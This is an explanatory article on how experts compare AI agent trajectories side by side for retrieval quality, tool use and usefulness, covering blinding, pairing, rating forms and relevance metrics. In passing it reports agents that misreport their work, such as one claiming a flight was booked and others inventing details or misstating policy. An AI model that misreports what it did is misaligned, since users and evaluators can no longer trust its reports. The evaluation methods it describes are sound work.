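# Expert side-by-side rating of AI agent trajectories for retrieval quality, tool use and usefulness

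## What is being compared, and why three judgements are needed

In expert side-by-side rating, people who know a subject evaluate AI agents by comparing the records of two attempts at the same task, without knowing which system made which attempt. Each record, usually called a trajectory, contains the agent's searches, the pages it opened, its calculations and its final answer. Raters make three judgements: which agent found better evidence (retrieval quality), which used its tools more soundly (tool-use soundness), and which attempt would better serve the person who set the task (overall usefulness).

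Developers usually evaluate an agent by running it on a fixed set of tasks and having a program mark the results, which is cheap and easy to repeat. Expert reading is slower and more expensive, so the case for it depends on whether trajectories contain something important that the program misses. They do, but how much is harder to determine than some of the published percentages suggest.

### What an agent leaves behind

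A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To make an agent, developers put the model in a loop. According to *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), the agent observes an environment, plans, calls tools, updates its memory and verifies outcomes in this loop. A tool is any outside function, such as a search engine, a database or a calculator. The model cannot run a tool itself, so it writes a request, known as a tool call, that names the tool and supplies the inputs. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. The model reads the result and decides what to do next, repeating the process until it writes a final answer.

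*Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines a trajectory as a sequence of steps (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ). Every step except the last has four parts: a thought (the model's reasoning about what to do), an action (the choice of a tool), the input to that tool, and an observation (what the tool returned). The last step holds the final answer. For coding agents, *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) also includes messages to and from the user, file edits, attempts to check the work and the final state of the code. Raters may not see all of this, because some systems keep the model's reasoning private.

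An agent's account of what it has done can be wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends its trajectory by saying that it has booked a flight. Anthropic uses the term "outcome" for whether a reservation exists in the database.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking each attempt automatically. The main score is usually the success rate, the share of tasks that the agent completes according to the rule. The rule may compare the final answer with a stored one, or run software tests on the agent's code. On τ-bench, a widely used set of simulated customer-service tasks, a program checks whether the run ended in the right state, for instance with the right order cancelled. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) uses this rule in its experiments for simplicity and consistency, but notes that checking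 only the end state overlooks efficiency and the quality of the interaction.

Two 2026 papers tried to measure what such checks miss, and their results differ widely. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens* (a different project with the same name), took 1,136 coding runs that had passed their tests and scored whether the agent explored, edited and tested in a sensible order, and whether it kept blindly retrying a failed fix. They classed 10.7% of the passes as lucky, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% to 23.2%. These figures depend on a cutoff taken from a pilot study, where it had separated passing runs from failing ones. An experienced programmer might start to object at a different point.

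Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) applied a stricter standard to τ-bench in *Beyond Task Completion*. They disqualified a success if the agent had broken any of several rules, for example by misstating company policy to the customer or inventing a detail it had never looked up. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes were disqualified. The judge was a language model, GPT-5, which was also one of the three agents being tested. The team reviewed 131 cases by hand and traced some of the problems to the benchmark, whose task definitions left out legitimate solutions.

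There is a gap between passing and working well, and its size depends heavily on what counts as a fault. Once someone has written a standard for faults, a program can apply it, but deciding whether a given shortcut matters in tax filing or software maintenance takes someone who knows the work.

### An invented example

A pairwise comparison asks which of two trajectories for the same task is better on a stated criterion. The rater does not have to score either one from 1 to 10, a scale that different raters use differently. *ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a related difficulty with LLM judges, which are language models that grade in place of people. When all the attempts are good and each is scored separately, the scores bunch together and the remaining differences are mostly noise. Blinding hides the names of the systems, so that a rater sees only "A" and "B" and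 cannot favour a system for its reputation.

In this invented example, someone has to make three filings with a government registry and asks an agent for the current fee and the total. The fee is $85 per filing, so the correct total is $255.

Run A searches once, opens the registry's official fee table, finds a fee of $85, and reports a total of $255 without using the available calculator. Run B searches four times and relies on an outdated third-party guide that lists the old fee of $70. It uses the calculator to multiply 3 × 70, gets $210, and presents a clear answer with one line per filing and the total underneath.

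Run A is clearly better on retrieval quality because its single search led to the official table from the body that sets the fee. Run B made four searches but ended at an outdated page, and the extra searches earn it no credit.

Tool-use soundness is harder to judge. Run B called the right tool for the sum, gave it well-formed inputs and copied the result correctly, while Run A did the sum unaided. A rater who concentrates on the calculation will prefer Run B. Another could object that searches are tool calls too, that Run B wasted several, and that multiplying 85 by three doesn't require a calculator. Raters must also decide whether 70 was a wrong input. If they decide it was, Run B is penalised for the bad web page under both retrieval and tool use. The instructions to raters have to settle these questions beforehand. If raters are instructed to take retrieved figures as given and to expect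 the calculator for every sum, Run B wins on tool use.

Run A is again the better run on overall usefulness. Anyone who acts on Run B's answer underpays by $45, and its neat layout makes the problem slightly worse by making the answer look trustworthy.

The verdicts are therefore A, B and A. A pass/fail check compares each total with $255, passes Run A, fails Run B and records nothing else. A developer repairing the second agent would need to know that its arithmetic was right but its choice of source was wrong, and the score doesn't show this. If the fee had never changed, the old guide would show $85, both runs would report $255, and both would pass. The check would not catch the second agent's reliance on an old page until the fee next rose.

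### Do the judgements really come apart?

Something similar has happened with real agents. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) asked agents for the total points scored by drivers over 28 in a 2012 Formula 1 race, and had an LLM judge check each trajectory against twelve yes-or-no questions about procedure. The agent built on GPT-4.1 found the right total, 46, but scored 84 out of 100 for compliance because it added up the points without the required code tool. The agent built on GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 but got the answer wrong, because it made a mistake in working out which drivers to count. This is only one of the study's twenty questions, and it is debatable whether adding up five numbers without the tool deserves any penalty, which Gritta and colleagues leave open.

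Over many tasks, the three judgements tend to agree. Podivilov and colleagues had LLM judges score coding agents separately on several qualities. Across 15 agents, the average score for tool calls correlated at 0.68 with the score for the end result, and at 0.40 with performance on formal checks such as software tests. Fifteen is a small sample for a correlation, but the pattern is believable because a better agent is usually better at most things. The three judgements are therefore not independent evidence about a system, but they can still disagree on a particular pair, and a reviewer can learn from those disagreements why one agent won.

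Anthropic advises that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the route it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that test designers did not foresee. This advice concerns tests that require particular tool calls in a particular order, and it seems right for those. An expert comparing two trajectories has no fixed sequence to enforce and can recognise an unfamiliar route as sound, though a rater with settled habits may still mark down a method merely for being different. Anthropic also tells developers to read trajectories regularly, partly to check whether the automatic grading is fair.

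What can be learned from a trajectory also depends on who reads it. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) tested whether a judge model's score for the process adds information once the outcome and cost of a run are known. Scores from four models of 4 to 14 billion parameters added nothing detectable, but scores from a 32-billion-parameter model on the same trajectories did add information. This result applies to people only by analogy, but it suggests that a weak reader can read a whole trajectory and learn little more than they would from the final result.

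### Rating the run or rating the answer

Many studies described as agent evaluations never show raters a trajectory. In *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), people compared 80 pairs of finished research reports blind and gave a preference overall and on five qualities, including evidence. A rater in that position can judge the sources a report cites, but can't tell whether the agent opened a better source and ignored it, or claimed to have run a calculation that it never ran. In the filing-fee example, a rater who saw only the two answers and didn't know the fee would see $255 in one and $210 in the other, with the tidier layout in the $210 answer.

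Rating outputs is a good way to find out which reports people prefer, but it cannot support a claim about how an agent searched or used its tools. Readers can't tell from the word "agent" in a study's title whether raters judged trajectories or only outputs.

Some studies fall in between. In *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), users compare two data analyses, each with a report, code, generated files and a log of the run, and cast one vote for the whole bundle. They can add reasons such as "More complete" or "Better code", but they don't have to open the log. *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) separates ratings of the report from ratings of the steps more clearly. Its 17 raters, university students and industry researchers, voted on pairs of final reports and could also approve or disapprove of individual steps. GPT Researcher ranked first on reports but had the lowest approval for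 its steps, at 75% compared with about 90% for each of the other two agents.

GPT Researcher's steps may have been rated poorly, despite its good results, because of how they were displayed and not because the work was poor. Each agent's developers decided what its steps would display, and GPT Researcher showed short, abstract messages in a loose order. Raters can judge only the displayed trajectory, so it is hard to compare two systems fairly when they log in different styles.

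Other studies do have people judge full trajectories, but on narrower questions. In *RideWay*, Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave people pairs of complete transcripts from agents that book car rides, with the model names hidden, and asked only which run was more efficient. Both runs in every pair had succeeded, so the raters did not have to judge task success. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three specialists in tool-calling agents read 100 trajectories one at a time and marked each as a pass or a fail.

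The three judgements have separate origins. Judging retrieval comes from search-engine evaluation, where assessors state which set of results they prefer. Judging tool use comes from benchmarks for tool-calling models, with procedures such as ToolEval. Judging usefulness comes from studies such as WebGPT, in which people choose between two answers. No standard questionnaire covers all three, so researchers write their own. For example, *Iterative Tool Usage Exploration for Multimodal Agents via Step-wise Preference Tuning* (2025) asked participants to score paired responses from 1 to 10 on code accuracy, tool effectiveness and content accuracy.

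The instructions that Zhang and colleagues wrote for research tasks are the closest thing to a joint form. A language model fills it in to produce a training signal for other models. It scores each path on planning, tool usage and how well the retrieved information covers the need, and each answer on relevance, accuracy, depth and clarity. These criteria cover most of what an expert review asks about in some form. The two halves count equally, and the run with the higher total wins. In the version for travel planning, however, the path carries 60% of the weight, so a run with a better search could win despite a worse answer. An expert who rates usefulness separately can say that Run B handled its calculator better and still recommend Run A to the person with three forms to file.

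## How pairs are built, blinded and put to the raters

Before raters read anything, the organisers of a review choose the tasks, run both systems on them, pair the runs, remove the systems' names and decide which run goes on the left. Papers usually describe these steps in an appendix, but the steps deserve more attention because raters can only compare what the organisers show them.

### Choosing tasks and running both systems

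A few dozen tasks can't represent everything people ask of an agent, so researchers tend to pick them for variety. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) had coding agents turn 33 design files into working web interfaces, with tasks chosen to vary in the kind of application, the number of screens and images, and the complexity of the navigation. An expert later rated outputs on 31 of these tasks, and on 71% of them at least one agent passed and at least one failed. Mixed results like these are useful in a small study, because when every agent fails a task, raters spend their time comparing poor runs.

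Raters can also bring their own questions. In *Deep Research Comparator*, people typed in whatever they wanted researched, and the platform sent each question to two of the three agents, chosen at random. The 176 questions collected this way are realistic, but usually only one person voted on each. To measure agreement, the team added four fixed questions for several raters to vote on.

Some tasks turn out to be faulty, as the hand review of τ-bench showed. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), annotators judge whether the question and its reference solution are usable before they see any answers. If either is unusable, they stop. An agent review could add this step with little extra work, and it prevents raters from calling a task unfair only after the agent they like has failed it.

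Both systems then attempt each task, ideally with the same tools, data and limits on time and tool calls. The right limits depend on the question being studied. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review of methods for evaluating tools in agents, separates the total effect of a new component from its effect under a fixed budget. Suppose a developer gives an agent a better search engine and the agent starts to search three times as often. Raters may prefer the new version for its thoroughness when calls are unlimited, but under a limit of ten calls, the extra searches leave fewer calls for other steps and the old version may win. Both results would be correct, so anyone who reports one has to state the budget.

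Agents given the same tools can still get different feedback from them. Gupta and Chandwani gave three commercial coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) access to the same tools, including one for previewing the web page. After a preview, Claude Code and Gemini CLI automatically received a structured report of any errors, while Codex had no equivalent mechanism and received the tool's raw output. Codex used the preview in 5 of 34 runs, compared with 30 of 32 for Claude Code and all 30 for Gemini CLI. An expert judging tool use would probably mark Codex down for not checking its work, though part of the fault might lie in how the agent was connected to the tool.

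In *Deep Research Comparator*, the agents used different search tools. GPT Researcher used a commercial search service, while the team's own baseline agent, Simple DeepResearch, searched ClueWeb22, a fixed collection of web pages. Raters comparing the two agents' retrieval would therefore partly be comparing their search engines. On an automatic benchmark, GPT Researcher scored 90.4 out of 100 for insight with commercial search and 78.0 with the benchmark's own search tool, which gives some idea of how much the search tool could matter. The run with commercial search also used a newer mode of GPT Researcher, so search may not account for the whole difference.

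*KARL* (2026), from Databricks, describes a search agent and a set of tests for it. The agents had a single search tool over fixed sets of documents, so changes in the live web could not favour any agent. With only one tool available, a rater can say little about the choice of tools.

### Which runs become pairs

The two runs in a pair must come from the same task, because agents behave differently on different tasks. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* cites an example from Cho and Park, who compared paired runs of the tasks where their agent had retrieved information and found that retrieval made the results worse. The agent had still done better on those tasks than on tasks where it skipped retrieval, but that comparison mixed the effect of retrieval with the difference between the tasks.

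Agents also give different results when they repeat a task, so the organisers need to set a rule for choosing among attempts before they see the results. Otherwise they could unintentionally pair a good run of one system with an ordinary run of the other. The experiments in *Where Natural Language Ends in Agents* (2026) covered 20 tasks with three attempts at each, which gives 60 pairs for every two systems. These pairs capture some of the variation between attempts, but they still cover only 20 different tasks.

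The rating work grows quickly when a study compares more than two systems. *RIFT* (2026) tests whether agents can rebuild a photographed scene as a simulation. Its six agents make 15 possible pairs on each task, or 150 pairs over ten tasks. Five raters each took four tasks, or 60 pairs, so that two people judged every pair. For each pair, they answered one question on the quality of the scene and one on whether a robot could work in it, for a total of 600 votes. The raters judged finished scenes, but having two people read every pair of trajectories would be much more work.

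Organisers also have to decide whether to keep runs that crash, exceed a limit or stop without an answer. Keeping them makes many pairs trivial, since almost anyone prefers an answer to an error message, and the usefulness votes then mostly reflect the success rate. Dropping them makes an unreliable agent look better than it is. Failure rates can differ enough for this to matter. In the speed tests in *KARL*, 4.0% of KARL's 2,700 runs failed or broke off early, compared with 11.1% for GPT 5.2. Han and colleagues left failed runs out of their car-booking study.

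*LH-Bench* shows that experts can prefer the less reliable agent. The expert compared deployed web interfaces, so a run that never deployed one left the expert nothing to compare. Codex reached deployment in 21 of 34 runs and Gemini CLI in all 30, yet Codex won 56.8% of its comparisons and Gemini CLI only 31.1%. A sensible policy is to report the number of failed runs beside the win rate and to exclude those runs from the vote on usefulness. If the aim is to find out what went wrong, there is a case for including them in the votes on retrieval and tool use, because a failed run may still contain a good search.

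### What blinding can and cannot hide

The organisers should hide any existing scores from the raters, as well as the systems' names. Gupta and Chandwani's expert saw neither the agents' identities nor the scores that language models had given them. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, the three specialists received the same instructions and evidence as the LLM judge but did not see its verdicts. This allows a fair comparison between the specialists and the judge later.

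Labels can unblind raters. In *Iterative Tool Usage Exploration for Multimodal Agents via Step-wise Preference Tuning*, participants read a "Chosen" and a "Rejected" response and then scored them. If those words appeared on the screen, the raters knew which response they were supposed to prefer.

Trajectories are harder to disguise than answers because they reveal more differences between systems, including tool names, message length, citation style and the amount of visible reasoning. In *Deep Research Comparator*, Simple DeepResearch displayed long passages of thought, each followed by an action, while GPT Researcher displayed brief messages. The platform labelled both agents anonymous, but an attentive rater could tell them apart after two or three questions.

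Speed can also reveal which agent is which. The platform showed each agent's steps as they arrived, and the Databricks team's comparison app also shows outputs live. In the speed tests, the median run took 18 seconds for KARL and 38 seconds for GPT 5.2, a difference that a rater watching both would soon notice. The organisers can prevent this by recording all the runs first and presenting them complete.

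The organisers can also convert the trajectories to a common layout, with one citation style, the same heading for every search and no brand names. A rater who is judging tool use has to know what each tool does, so the organisers must keep its description even if they remove its name. Evening out length requires cutting content, and the organisers might cut steps that a rater would have objected to.

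The length of an output can reveal which system produced it. In the human study in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026), every pair contained output from the same two systems, the team's own EvalAgent and a baseline. Both wrote plans and code for evaluating an agent. Across 20 agents, EvalAgent averaged 289 lines of code in two files, while the baseline averaged 1,902 lines in between eight and nine files. The raters did not know which system was which, but they could easily have learned to recognise the one with shorter output. A rater who preferred it in the first five cases could then have favoured it in the other 35 without looking as closely.

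The preference could still be right, because the written criteria favoured brevity. A plan as complete as its rival but at least 50 lines shorter was meant to win on plan quality. Even so, 40 verdicts from one person may reflect fewer than 40 fresh judgments.

To check the blinding, organisers can ask raters, after they have voted, which system they think produced each run. With two systems and 40 pairs, random guessing would give about 20 correct answers, and would give 27 or more only about 2% of the time. A high score doesn't prove that the blinding failed, because raters who correctly believe one system is better can identify it just by naming the run they preferred. It therefore helps to ask what gave the system away. If raters cite the quality of the answer, there is no cause for concern, but a reason such as "it always puts its sources in a table" points to a leak that the organisers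 can fix.

Raters who have never heard of the systems can't name them, but they can guess whether two runs from different pairs came from the same system. Asking them to guess this tests for the kind of recognition that Zhou and colleagues' design permits. Zhou and colleagues gave their raters six steps to follow, none of which involves naming the systems or guessing whether two runs came from the same one.

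#### When hiding more makes the judgement worse

The Databricks app has an optional blind mode that hides model names and citations until the rater has recorded a preference. This helps because citation style can identify a system, and a long list of sources can impress people who never open them. But citations also connect each claim to a document. Without them, a rater can judge how the answer reads and perhaps whether it is correct, but has trouble telling which agent relied on better evidence. The mode therefore works well for votes on overall preference but poorly for judging retrieval. *KARL* gives no results from these votes, so readers cannot tell whether hiding the citations changed them.

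Revealing the material in stages would avoid the conflict. The business study already does this. Its annotators write their own marking criteria before they see the model's answer, grade the answer by those criteria, and only then see the automatic criteria and scores. In a review of agents, the rater could first read the two answers with the citations hidden and record which is more useful. The interface would then lock that vote and reveal the citations and trajectories, and the rater would judge retrieval and tool use. A second vote on usefulness at the end would show how often the trajectory changed the rater's mind.

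### Left, right and reading order

People may favour whichever run they read first, or whichever is on the left. Random placement stops this bias from consistently helping one system, though it doesn't remove it. *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025), in which people compared short reports built around charts, randomised both the sides and the order of the pairs. The order matters because raters get tired and their standards settle as they go.

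In a small study, assigning sides by coin flip can leave a noticeable imbalance. With 40 pairs, a given system will usually appear on the left between 14 and 26 times. The organisers can avoid this by fixing the number at 20 and randomising only which 20 pairs those are. If two people rate every pair, one can see it with the sides swapped.

Researchers can run a stronger check with LLM judges than with human raters by asking the same model to judge each pair twice, with the sides swapped the second time. *Where Natural Language Ends in Agents* does this and counts contradictory verdicts as ties. A person would remember the first reading, so a second one an hour later would mostly test memory.

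Gupta and Chandwani checked afterwards for a side preference. Their expert chose side A in 52% of votes, and they concluded that there was no position bias. But with only 135 votes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 60%, so they could have missed a modest lean to one side. Random placement keeps any such lean from giving either system a systematic advantage.

Another useful test is to include a few pairs in which both runs come from the same system. Podivilov and colleagues did this with their LLM judge, which gives each pair a signed score. When the model GLM-5.1 produced both runs, the average scores for tool calls were between −0.04 and 0.02, very close to the ideal score of zero. Human raters could take the same test. A rater who keeps finding clear winners in such pairs is reacting either to the runs' positions or to ordinary variation between runs.

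### Training the raters and paying for their time

Zhou and colleagues describe how they prepared their raters in more detail than most studies do. They recruited three experts, each with at least three years of machine-learning or AI engineering, experience of developing agents and no earlier part in building EvalAgent. Each attended a two-hour training session with five practice cases and a round of calibration, in which raters compare their verdicts and settle differences in how they read the criteria. In the main study, the experts judged 40 pairs, made from 20 agents with two sets of requirements each.

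The raters received the agent's source code, records of its runs (called traces in the paper), and a plan and code from each of the two systems. They spent 15 to 20 minutes getting to know the agent, then 20 to 30 minutes on each system's work. They compared the work on five points: how well it met the user's requirements, the relevance of its measures, the quality of its code, the quality of its plan, and whether the code followed the plan. On each point they chose A, B or tie and gave a short reason.

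Raters compared evaluations of agents rather than the agents' trajectories. They had the traces as background, with instructions to judge the quality of the evaluation and disregard that of the agent. Experts preferred EvalAgent in 79.5% of comparisons and the baseline in 10.0%, with 10.5% ties. These percentages match 159, 20 and 21 of 200 verdicts on single points. They can't be shares of the 40 pairs, because 79.5% of 40 is 31.8.

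The time the experts needed is the most transferable part of the study. Judging a pair took an expert 68 minutes on average, and all three experts judged all 40 pairs, so each spent a little over 45 hours. Together they spent 136 hours, or 142 with training, which is about three and a half hours of expert time per pair. Reading trajectories could be quicker or slower. Traces in the same benchmark average 145 recorded events, and some have more than 350, so a rater who compares two of them and also checks the sources has a lot to read.

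A good display saves some of that time. The interface built for *Just Do It!?* (2025), a study of agents that pursue a goal blindly, shows the task next to the whole trajectory, with the reasoning, action and screenshot for each step, and lets raters move backwards and forwards. It also explains the task, with cues about the fault under study. Such cues help raters confirm a known fault, but in an open comparison they would steer raters towards one kind of mistake.

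Other studies have used few raters. *Learning to Use Tools via Cooperative and Interactive Agents* (2024) had three "well-educated volunteers" score 30 sampled cases. In *LH-Bench*, one domain expert cast all 135 votes on web interfaces, which keeps the standard consistent but makes it impossible to separate the agents' quality from that expert's taste.

Training also has to teach raters to score each criterion separately, so that they don't count a bad source like the old fee guide twice. For example, in the form that Zhang and colleagues wrote for their LLM judge, the section on the research path excludes the interpretation of what the agent found.

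### What the raters can answer

The form of the answer affects the result more than it might seem to. Take a variation on the filing-fee example in which both runs find the $85 fee and report $255, but Run B sets out its answer more neatly. One rater with one opinion would leave quite different records:

| Form of answer | What the rater records |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | B |
| A, B or tie | Tie |
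| Strength of preference | B slightly better |
| Choice with confidence | B, fairly sure |
| Separate scores out of 10 | A: 8, B: 8 |

Forced choice produces a decision on every pair, which is valuable in a small study, but it records a weak preference or none at all the same way as a strong one. The experiment in *Deep Research Comparator* offered only two buttons, one for each agent. When several people voted on the four fixed questions, Simple DeepResearch and GPT Researcher split the vote evenly on three of them. The raters may have seen no difference and clicked at random, or half may have firmly preferred each report, and there is no way to tell which from the votes. The released platform adds the buttons "Tie" and "Both are bad".

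That platform also makes votes on individual steps optional. People cast 1,281 of them across 352 runs, an average of fewer than four per run. Raters chose which steps to vote on, so a missing vote could mean that the rater approved of the step or had lost interest. The platform has no logins, so nobody can check whether a few people cast most of the votes.

Allowing ties solves the problem of the shrug but leaves the analyst with the problem of how to count them. *Where Natural Language Ends in Agents* gives a win 1 point, a tie half a point and a loss 0, and takes the average over N tasks and R repetitions:

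p = (1 / NR) × Σ q

Here q is the number of points the system earns in one comparison. *RIFT* leaves ties out and ranks agents by the share of decided pairs they win. Zhou and colleagues' 159 wins, 21 ties and 20 losses can validly be reported as 84.8% under the half-point rule, 88.8% under the decided-pair rule, or 79.5% as the plain share of wins.

The number of ties also depends on the instructions. Zhou and colleagues told raters to declare a tie only when the two were genuinely equivalent. But their criteria also required a tie on meeting requirements when the requirement was too general to compare against, and half of the 40 pairs had general requirements. Some of the 21 ties may therefore be due to this rule more than to the systems.

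A graded answer records how much better one run is than the other. Podivilov and colleagues' judge gives a whole-number score for one quality at a time, and the raters in *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* moved a slider for each quality before making an overall choice. Grades separate a narrow win from a large one, which matters to a developer deciding whether an upgrade is worth paying for. As with scores out of 10, though, raters use the scale differently, so one may call a difference "much better" when another would call it "slightly better".

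Confidence is separate from strength of preference, although forms sometimes mix the two. A rater can be certain that Run B is slightly better, because the only difference is the layout. In another pair, the same rater may only suspect that Run A is far better, because the answer depends on a point of tax law. Organisers can use low confidence ratings to decide where to send a second expert. If the form has room for only one extra question, strength is probably more useful for comparing systems and confidence for managing the review.

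The remaining option is to have raters score each run separately, which lets researchers compare runs that no rater has seen side by side. *Iterative Tool Usage Exploration* used 1-to-10 scales, with short written examples of what low, middling and high scores meant. In *Learning to Use Tools*, volunteers rated on a three-point scale whether the agent had called its tools in a logical order and whether the results could support an answer.

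### Why comparing is easier, and what it misses

Scoring a run out of 10 requires a rater to settle on what a 7 looks like and keep to that standard for weeks, whereas judging which of two runs found the better source only requires looking at both sources. Zhou and colleagues cite the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's 1927 work and recent studies of LLM judges to support the view that relative judgements are more reliable than separate scores and need less calibration. Their own high figures don't test this view, because they did not collect separate scores from their experts.

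Scores from human raters bunch together just as those from LLM judges do. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians scored 25 answers by people and 75 by language models to difficult medical questions, without knowing the source. Both groups of answers had a median of 4.0 for clarity and 4.0 for reliability. The human answers still did better on both measures in statistical tests, because the scores were distributed differently around the median.

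*LH-Bench* includes a second set of tasks, in which agents make educational videos. A model that can watch video scored each one separately, and Gupta and Chandwani then compared the scores in pairs. On a three-point scale, 26.9% of 275 comparisons were ties. On a five-point scale the share fell to 13.8%, close to the 13.1% among human experts who had compared the videos directly. People and models may differ in other ways, but a three-point scale can hide differences that a direct comparison would catch.

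A serious weakness of comparison is that one run wins even when both are bad. Gupta and Chandwani's expert also rated the web interfaces on a five-point scale, where a 4 meant the design was sound but the details needed another round of engineering work, and a 5 meant it was ready for use. Only 60% of the winning interfaces scored 4 or higher. On four of the 31 tasks, none of the rated outputs did, so an agent could win every vote on those tasks without producing anything a company would publish.

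Gemini CLI won far fewer comparisons than Claude Code, which won 55.1% of its own. But when Gemini CLI won, its work met the standard about as often as Claude Code's did (52.4% of the time, against 54.5%). From the win rates alone, one would expect a much larger gap in the quality of their best work.

Scoring each answer separately can show both whether it is acceptable and how it compares with others. In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, reviewers scored a model's answers to 50 radiation oncology questions alongside answers from three clinicians. They rated 80% of the model's answers acceptable or better, and scored the model below all three clinicians on 18% of the questions. A vote between the model and one clinician would not have shown how many of the answers were acceptable.

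For trajectories, the easiest remedy is to keep the comparison and add one plain question about each run, such as whether the rater would give the answer to the person who asked for it. The question takes a few seconds, and the rater has already spent an hour or so reading.

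## Judging retrieval quality

Retrieval quality is how well an agent found, chose and covered the evidence its task needed. If the only question is which run retrieved better, one rater may count sources while another looks for the one decisive page. Narrower questions give raters something definite to check and help organisers see why two raters disagreed.

Suppose a tenant asks an agent how much notice a landlord must give before raising the rent. State law requires 30 days, but a city ordinance requires 60 days for large increases like this tenant's. An agent that finds only the state law will give the wrong answer and cite a real statute for it.

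### Five things to check

The rater can start with the queries. A well-aimed query includes the conditions that matter, here the city and the size of the increase. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) searched the trajectories of research agents for unsupported claims and faulty plans. They call it "restriction neglect" when an agent silently drops a condition, such as "full-time" in a job search. On tasks chosen to provoke errors, five agents left 4% to 28% of the conditions unaddressed, by the team's automatic measure.

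A search that finds nothing is not a fault in itself. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, had experts mark the harmful errors in 2,790 trajectories. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes the agent recovered from did not count as errors on their own.

Raters should judge search results by their relevance to the task rather than to the query, because a page can match the query perfectly and still be of little use. If the agent searched for the state's notice period, for example, the statute matches the query, but the tenant still needs the ordinance.

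Coverage is whether the run found everything the answer depends on, in this case both laws. Listing the necessary evidence before opening either trajectory helps the rater notice gaps that a fluent answer can obscure.

Whether a source is reliable and current enough depends on the question. The city's own website is a better source for the ordinance than a landlord's blog, unless the city has left an old version online. An encyclopedia is fine for the history of rent control but not for a rule that changed last month.

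Finally, the answer should be based on what the agent found. An agent might open the ordinance and still tell the tenant 30 days. Wang and colleagues' automatic auditor sorts the support for a claim into four levels, which human raters could also use. Support is direct if the evidence establishes the claim, weak if the decisive link is partial or unchecked, missing if nothing establishes the claim, and conflicting if the evidence contradicts it.

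Zhan and colleagues distinguish fabrication from misattribution. A fabricated claim has no support in the material the agent retrieved. A misattributed claim cites a page that doesn't support it, although another retrieved page may. So a misattributed claim may come from a mistake in the writing rather than a poor search.

It makes sense to record support on a separate line of the form, so that a developer can tell a poor search from poor use of its results. Poor use may be the bigger problem. After adjusting for how often each stage of work occurred, Wang and colleagues found a relatively low error rate in retrieval and much higher rates in decision-making and in the final answer.

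### A comparative question with anchors

After these checks, the rater gives one verdict on the pair. Anchors, which are short descriptions of what each verdict means, keep different raters to roughly the same standard. For the tenant's task, the question could be "Which run found and used better evidence?", with these anchors:

| Verdict | When to choose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A better | Run A used evidence that could change the answer and that Run B missed, or had a clearly more reliable or current source for it | A relied on the ordinance, B only on the state law |
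| B better | The same advantage, in favour of Run B | Both cited the ordinance, but A read a version that the city has since amended |
| Tie | The differences in evidence could not change the answer | Both relied on the ordinance, and A also opened four news stories that repeat it |

Under these anchors, a run gets credit only for evidence it "found and used". If Run A opens the ordinance but ignores it, and Run B never finds it, the runs tie. A question about finding alone would favour Run A, and other organisers might reasonably prefer to reward the better search. The form also needs a box for "neither run had the necessary evidence", to distinguish a tie between two failures from a tie between two good searches.

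### Graded relevance and precision at k

Raters can back up a verdict by grading individual pages. Graded relevance replaces a yes-or-no label with a scale. On a scale for the tenant's task, 0 could mean no help, 1 background, 2 a second-hand account of a relevant rule, and 3 the text of a law that settles part of the question. Here are the first five pages each run opened:

| Position | Run A | Grade | Run B | Grade |
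|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | City ordinance | 3 | Tenants' guide to state law | 2 |
| 2 | Property advert | 0 | News story on state law | 2 |
| 3 | Tenants' guide to state law | 2 | History of rent control | 1 |
| 4 | Another city's ordinance | 0 | Landlords' guide to state law | 2 |
| 5 | History of rent control | 1 | Property advert | 0 |

Precision at k is the share of the first k results that are relevant:

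P@k = (relevant results among the first k) / k

If pages graded 2 or higher count as relevant, precision at 5 is 40% for Run A (2 of 5 pages) and 60% for Run B (3 of 5). Run B scores higher even though none of its pages mentions the 60-day rule. If only pages graded 3 count, Run A scores 20% and Run B scores zero.

The cutoff for relevance can matter just as much in practice. In *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents*, Krishnan (2025) had a language model grade retrieved records from 1 to 10. Every query had at least one relevant record with a cutoff of 6, but half had none with a cutoff of 10. Krishnan chose 6, partly to avoid having queries with no relevant records.

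Discounted cumulative gain, or DCG, keeps the grades and gives more weight to results near the top. Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008), in *Here or There*, give a common version, in which relᵢ is the grade of the result at position i:

DCG@k = Σ (2^relᵢ − 1) / log₂(i + 1), summed from i = 1 to k

Under DCG, a page with grade 3 contributes 7 points at the top of the list, and a page with grade 2 contributes 3. Run A gets 8.9 and Run B gets 6.7, which reverses their ranking by precision. DCG gives less weight to pages lower in the list, which suits people, who read from the top and may stop early. This makes less sense for an agent that reads all five pages, so organisers who use DCG on trajectories should check that the result doesn't depend on page order.

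### Why recall is harder

Recall is the share of all relevant pages that a run found. Raters can count the pages a run found, but on the open web nobody knows how many relevant pages exist.

The usual substitute is to pool the results and treat the relevant pages in the pool as the full set. With a cutoff of 2, the tenant's two runs found four different relevant pages. Run A found two of these and Run B found three, so their pooled recall is 50% and 75%. If ten relevant pages exist, their true recall is 20% and 30%. Both runs share a denominator, so pooled recall keeps them in the right order but shows only which run found more relevant pages. If neither run had found the ordinance, it would be missing from the pool, and the rater could not tell this from the scores.

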